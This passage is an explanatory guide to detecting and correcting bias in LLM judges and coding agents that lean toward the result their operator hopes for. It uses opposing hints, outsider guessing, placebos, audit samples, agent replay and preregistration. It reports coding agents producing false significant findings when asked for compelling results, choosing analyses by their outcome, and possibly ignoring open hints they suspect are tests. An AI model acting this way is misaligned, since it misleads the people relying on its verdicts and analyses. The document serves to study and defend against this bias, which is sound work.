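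## Measuring the effect and correcting for it

After an operator deletes its stated hope from the prompt, its judge's verdicts may still lean towards the answer it wants, because other cues may remain. Some cues have to stay, such as a savings target that the same model needs for another part of its job. The refund firm then needs to measure how far the remaining cues could have shifted its verdicts, and to correct its figures if the shift is large.

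### Hinting in both directions

One way to deal with an unknown influence on participants is to add known influences in opposite directions. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth did this in seven online experiments with about 19,000 people. The weak hint told participants that the researchers expected them to give, invest or work either more or less than they normally would. The strong hint told participants they would be doing the researchers a favour by doing so.

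Let *a* be the average answer people would give if they had no wish to please anyone. Let *a*⁻ be the average after a hint for less and *a*⁺ the average after a hint for more. Then, under two assumptions,

a⁻ ≤ a ≤ a⁺

The first assumption is that people on balance go along with a hint instead of defying it. The second is that the hint tells them more about the researchers' wishes than the cues already present, so that a hint against those cues can cancel them. The hint must also leave the task itself unchanged. The difference between two conditions, 1 and 0, then lies between

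a⁻(1) − a⁺(0) and a⁺(1) − a⁻(0)

Weak hints in opposite directions produced answers 0.13 standard deviations apart on average, and strong hints produced answers 0.6 apart. One experiment measured how much harder people work at a tedious typing task when they are paid for it. The estimated effect of pay ranged from 0.67 to 0.75 standard deviations with weak hints and from 0.23 to 1.21 with strong hints. Both ranges are above zero, so a wish to please could not account for the whole effect. The width of these ranges depends on the task and the participants. Winichakul and colleagues used nearly the same request for a favour and saw much smaller shifts.

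The refund firm could run its claims once with "We expect to reject fewer of these claims than usual" and once with "more" in place of "fewer". The table gives invented rejection rates for three possible results, with a placebo sentence for comparison.

| | Hint for fewer | Placebo | Hint for more | No added sentence | Range from the hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hints work as intended | 39% | 43% | 47% | 43% | 39–47% |
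| Any added sentence lowers the rate by 5 points | 36% | 38% | 40% | 43% | 36–40% |
| Any added sentence lowers the rate by 3 points | 36% | 40% | 44% | 43% | 36–44% |

In the first row, the undistorted rate lies between 39% and 47%, so the remaining cues can't have moved the observed 43% by more than 4 points. In the second row, both hints push the same way, as the warning of retraining and the promise of deployment did on average in the stakes study. The firm can see that the method has failed because the range excludes the observed rate. The third row is more dangerous because its range includes 43% and looks sound, but both ends are 3 points too low, which can be detected only with the placebo. If the effects add up, the firm can correct the range by raising both ends by 3 points.

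The method also fails if a judge moves against the hint. When de Quidt and his co-authors had people do a task first without a hint and then with a strong one, about 65% moved as requested, 30% didn't move and 5% moved the other way. A few people moving the other way hardly affect an average over thousands, but a firm usually relies on one model. If that model moves against the hint, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 seemed to when Wang and Song offered it a bonus, the two ends of the range swap.

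The firm can't detect every failure this way. A judge might treat an explicit hint as a test and ignore it, but still follow a subtler cue elsewhere in the prompt. De Quidt and colleagues warn that their bounds are invalid if participants are used to second-guessing what experimenters want. The range would then be narrow and falsely reassuring, so the firm also needs to know which cues in its prompt reveal the answer it prefers.

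### Asking an outsider which result the operator wants

Orne (1969), in *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls*, recommends asking people what they think an experiment is meant to show. The obvious way is to interview participants afterwards, but neither the participant nor the experimenter wants to probe very far. A participant who admits to having guessed the purpose may be disqualified, and the experimenter would then have to find a replacement. Orne calls this shared reluctance a "pact of ignorance".

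Orne's "non-experiment" avoids the problem by using people who never take part. They see the room, the equipment and the instructions, and give the answers they think they would have given as participants. In a drug study, they would see the pill but not swallow it. If their answers match those of the real participants, the real participants could have guessed what the researcher hoped to find. The match doesn't show that the real participants acted on that guess, and Orne insists that no such comparison can prove a demand effect.

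Interviewing participants can explain a puzzling result. An early laboratory study of lie detectors found that people who believed the machine had caught them became harder to catch the next time, which contradicted interrogators' experience. Gustafson and Orne interviewed students who had taken part in a repeat of the study, and many said they had hoped to be caught because they thought only habitual liars could fool the machine. Gustafson and Orne then told one group that only habitual liars could fool the machine, and told another that highly intelligent and mature people could. In both groups, people were harder to detect on the second trial if the first had gone as they hoped. The early finding probably depended on participants' hope of being caught, which the instructions never mentioned.

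The refund firm can run a non-experiment, in which it shows a separate model the complete prompt, including the rubric, the answer form and the tool descriptions, and asks which verdict the sender hopes for, with "can't tell" as an option. It should ask the same question about a bare prompt that mentions only a retailer and its refund rules, because a model may guess "rejections" for any retailer. Suppose the model guesses "rejections" in 38 of 50 runs with the full prompt and in 12 of 50 with the bare one. Then something in the rubric or the form signals the preferred verdict, and the firm can remove one part at a time until the model guesses "rejections" less often.

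If the outside model can't guess, the prompt may still contain a cue, because judges can respond to cues that they never mention.

The method is especially suited to long conversations. Orne wanted to question participants at several points in an experiment, but a question could alert them to what he was asking about, so he needed a fresh group for each point. A researcher can copy a conversation with a coding agent after 10, 20 and 40 turns and ask the copies the question without affecting the original. This would show when a week of follow-up questions starts to reveal the finding the researcher wants.

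### Repeated neutral runs and placebo sentences

A firm can't interpret a difference in results between two versions of a prompt until it knows how much two runs of the same prompt differ. Suppose two neutral runs disagree on 64 of 1,000 refund claims. If each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, the difference between the two runs' total rejections has a standard deviation of √64, or 8 claims. A difference of up to about 16 claims, or 1.6 points, is therefore consistent with chance. If the firm compares one neutral run with one run whose prompt signals a preferred answer, it can't take a one-point shift as evidence that the signal had an effect.

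Testing more models produces more false positives. If a firm tests a sentence that has no effect on 25 models, using the usual 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one apparent effect is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%. The firm should then retest any model that seems to respond, using new claims. It should also alternate the neutral and hopeful requests rather than run them in separate rounds. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that a provider may update a model without notice between two rounds of a study, which can look like an effect of the prompt.

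Repeating runs doesn't remove a judge's consistent reactions to irrelevant text. UK AISI notes that automated graders seem to have systematic biases distinct from random noise, such as a preference for longer outputs. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), which tested 11 judge models on safety questions, found that apologetic language alone could skew their preferences by up to 98%. That language was in the responses under review, not in the operator's instructions, but the finding shows how strongly a judge can react to wording unrelated to the merits of a case.

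A single placebo sentence may have an unusual effect on the model, so the firm should use several. One could match the hopeful sentence in length, tone and position. Another should contain the verdict word without expressing a hope, for example "We keep records of rejected claims for seven years." If that sentence raises rejections as much as "We are hoping to see most of these claims rejected", the model is probably reacting to the word.

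### Correcting a total with an audit sample

If the firm finds a bias that it can't remove, it can have people label a random sample of the claims and use the difference to correct its total:

corrected rate = model's rate on all claims + (people's rate − model's rate on the sample)

The people must not see the firm's hope or the model's verdicts, or they might lean the same way.

The model rejected 36% of the 10,000 claims, but only 33% deserved rejection. Suppose that people label 500 of the claims at random, approving 40 that the model rejected and rejecting 25 that it approved. Their rejection rate is 3 points lower than the model's on that sample, so subtracting 3 points from 36% gives a corrected rate of 33%. The margin of error is about 3.2 points, so the firm still couldn't rule out 36% as the true rate. Cutting the margin to 1.6 points would take about 2,000 labels. Without the model's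 verdicts, people would have to label about 850 claims, rather than 500, for the same 3.2-point margin.

The correction adjusts the firm's statistics but doesn't change its decisions on individual claims. Customers whose claims the model wrongly rejected still don't get refunds unless they happen to be in the audit sample. A correction for the whole batch may also be wrong for one region, so an analyst who wants to compare regions needs an audit sample from each.

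In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah object that correction methods such as prediction-powered inference can miss real effects when samples are small and don't prevent p-hacking. An analyst can correct the results of six prompts and still report only the one she likes, because the corrected results all estimate the same value but still differ by chance.

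### Replaying an agent on parts of the data

Auditing labels doesn't help when a coding agent has chosen its analysis because the result looked good. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich propose a correction for this in *Inference after coding agents* (November 2026). When they asked four leading agents for a compelling finding in simulated data with no real effects, the agents reported a significant one between 54% and 98% of the time.

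Their method tests whether the agent would have chosen the same analysis if the result had looked worse:

1. Save the agent's analysis code and the p-value it reported, *p*.
2. Draw many smaller random samples from the data and run the saved code on each. This is cheap, because it doesn't involve the agent.
3. Sort the samples into those where the code gives a p-value of *p* or lower and those where it gives a higher one.
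4. Restart the agent with its original prompt on some samples from each group, and record how often it picks the same analysis.

Let *f* be the share of favourable samples on which the agent picks that analysis again, and *u* the share of unfavourable ones. Then

corrected p = p × f ÷ [p × f + (1 − p) × u]

If *f* and *u* are equal, the agent wasn't choosing by results and the p-value doesn't change. If an agent reports *p* = 0.03 and picks the same analysis on 60% of favourable samples (*f*) but 20% of unfavourable ones (*u*), the corrected value is 0.085, which is no longer significant. In simulations, the correction reduced the rate of false findings to roughly the intended 5%.

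The method doesn't depend on how the agent describes its own search. On the immigration data that 73 human teams had analysed, GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to restrain itself, yet it picked its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. But replaying takes time and money, since choosing an analysis took an agent up to 157,000 times as long as running its code. The agent must also describe its final analysis accurately and choose it often enough for it to appear in the replays, and an agent given an open-ended request such as "find me something interesting" may never make the same choice twice.

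The method has two larger gaps when the operator has a preferred finding. Gunsilius and colleagues assume that the researcher wrote the prompt without reacting to the data, so the correction doesn't cover an analyst who dislikes a table and asks for another version. The correction also detects only choices that depend on the results. If the operator's hope leads the agent to the same slanted analysis on every sample, *f* and *u* are equal and the correction changes nothing. The same is true if the hope has already biased the labels the agent is analysing.

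### Committing to a model that doesn't exist yet

Researchers normally guard against p-hacking by preregistering, or publishing their analysis plan before they collect data. This offers little protection when the data come from a model that anyone can query, because a researcher can privately test prompts first. In June 2026, Thomas and colleagues proposed committing to the prompts, settings, statistical tests and a list of eligible model families, then running the analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. Between August 2025 and May 2026, the median wait for an eligible model would have been about ten days.

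Thomas and colleagues tried 11 prompts and settings on up to 20 models in two tasks where they knew the right answer. One task was to find AI-written texts among 100 peer reviews from 2020, which should have included none. In the other, the model judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary was lower in calories, and the second day should have been lower about half the time. A combination of model and settings counted as a successful hack if it missed the true figure by at least 3 points in the desired direction. In 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries, the same settings failed to produce the false result on the next model. In the run they had preregistered, 6 of 7 hacks failed.

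The diary result is less impressive than it looks. By the reported figures, about a quarter of the combinations produced a false result in that task. If success on one model were unrelated to success on the next, about 75% of the hacks would fail to carry over, and the observed share was 73%. Most of these hacks may therefore have been chance results on 100 items. In the review task, about one in eight combinations produced a false result, but 26% of the hacks carried over, so some settings did have an effect that persisted across models. Committing to one combination in advance still helps in both tasks, because the researcher can't keep searching until something works.

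One of the 11 prompts signalled a preferred answer by describing the diet under study as promising, and it also added rules for unclear entries. This prompt didn't help the diet. Across the 17 models with results for both prompts, the second day won 49.4% of the time with this prompt and 50.4% with the plain one. The matching prompt for the reviews described AI detection as promising and told the model how to weigh generic phrasing. It raised the share of reviews labelled as AI-written from 0.4% to 1.5%, mostly in OpenAI's models. The instruction about generic phrasing may explain that increase just as well as the hopeful description does.

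Preregistration limits the researcher's search but does not remove a hope expressed in the registered prompt, because the next model will receive the same sentence. It also suits a study better than it suits a refund desk, which has to settle claims every day.

### A complete test for an operator

The refund firm can test whether its judge favors the answer the firm hopes for by running one experiment that varies the preferred answer, how plainly the prompt expresses the preference, and who holds it. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) used part of this design. It tested requests to support a position and requests to challenge it, each made through explicit instructions and through implicit framing. But an instruction to take a side is stronger than a hope, so the firm needs to write its own prompt sentences that express only a hope.

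| | Hope for rejections | Hope for approvals |
|---|---|---|
| The firm, stated | "We hope to see most of these claims rejected." | "We hope to see most of these claims approved." |
| The firm, implied | "Our department will close if payouts stay this high." | "Our department will close if we keep losing customers over refunds." |
| A rival, stated | "A rival firm hopes to see most of these claims rejected." | "A rival firm hopes to see most of these claims approved." |
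| A rival, implied | "A rival's refund department will close if its payouts stay this high." | "A rival's refund department will close if it keeps losing customers over refunds." |

The firm adds two neutral runs and two placebos to these eight versions, and one of the placebos contains the verdict words. Every version tells the judge to decide by applying the written rules to the facts. The firm sends each claim as a separate request, shuffles the order of the versions and uses one fixed release of the model. It should also write two or three variants of each sentence and spread them over the claims, so that the result doesn't depend on a single wording.

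The claims should include clear and borderline ones. The firm can identify the borderline claims from earlier runs in which the model's verdict varied, but it shouldn't reuse those runs as the baseline. People who know nothing about the versions decide the correct verdict for each claim. For an 80% chance of detecting a real shift at the usual 5% level, the number of claims needed is roughly

n ≈ 7.8 × D ÷ s²

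where *D* is the share of claims on which two neutral runs disagree and *s* is the smallest shift that matters, both as proportions. If neutral runs disagree on 20% of borderline claims and the firm cares about shifts of 5 points, it needs about 620. If they disagree on 2% of clear claims and it cares about 2 points, it needs about 390. The hopes will cause some disagreements of their own, so 700 borderline and 400 clear claims would be safer. With 12 runs, that makes 13,200 requests.

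The firm should name its main comparison before it starts. The best choice is the rejection rate on borderline claims when the firm says it hopes for rejections, minus the rate when it says it hopes for approvals. Both versions add nearly the same text, so the general effect of adding a sentence largely cancels out. The firm can then locate any damage using the verdict shift against the placebos, the harmful flip rate, and the judge's sensitivity and threshold.

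| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Verdicts follow the firm's hope in both directions but not the rival's | The judge infers what its operator wants and conforms |
| Verdicts follow the rival's hope just as much | The judge reacts to the words, or treats anyone's hope as evidence |
| All versions, placebos included, move verdicts the same way | Added text has an effect, and the test shows no conformity |
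| Implied hopes move verdicts and stated ones don't | The judge may recognise an open hope as a test, so the firm should look for indirect cues in its real prompts |
| Only borderline verdicts move | The threshold has probably shifted, and people should review close calls |
| Clear verdicts move too | The hope can outweigh decisive evidence, and the firm shouldn't use this judge while any cue remains |
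| Nothing moves by more than the neutral runs differ | Any effect is probably smaller than the test could detect |

In the last case, the firm should report the margin of error with the null result, because a test of this size could easily miss a 2-point shift on borderline claims. The result also applies only to the model and the kind of claim that the firm tested. The firm should repeat at least the main comparison whenever the provider releases a new version of the model.
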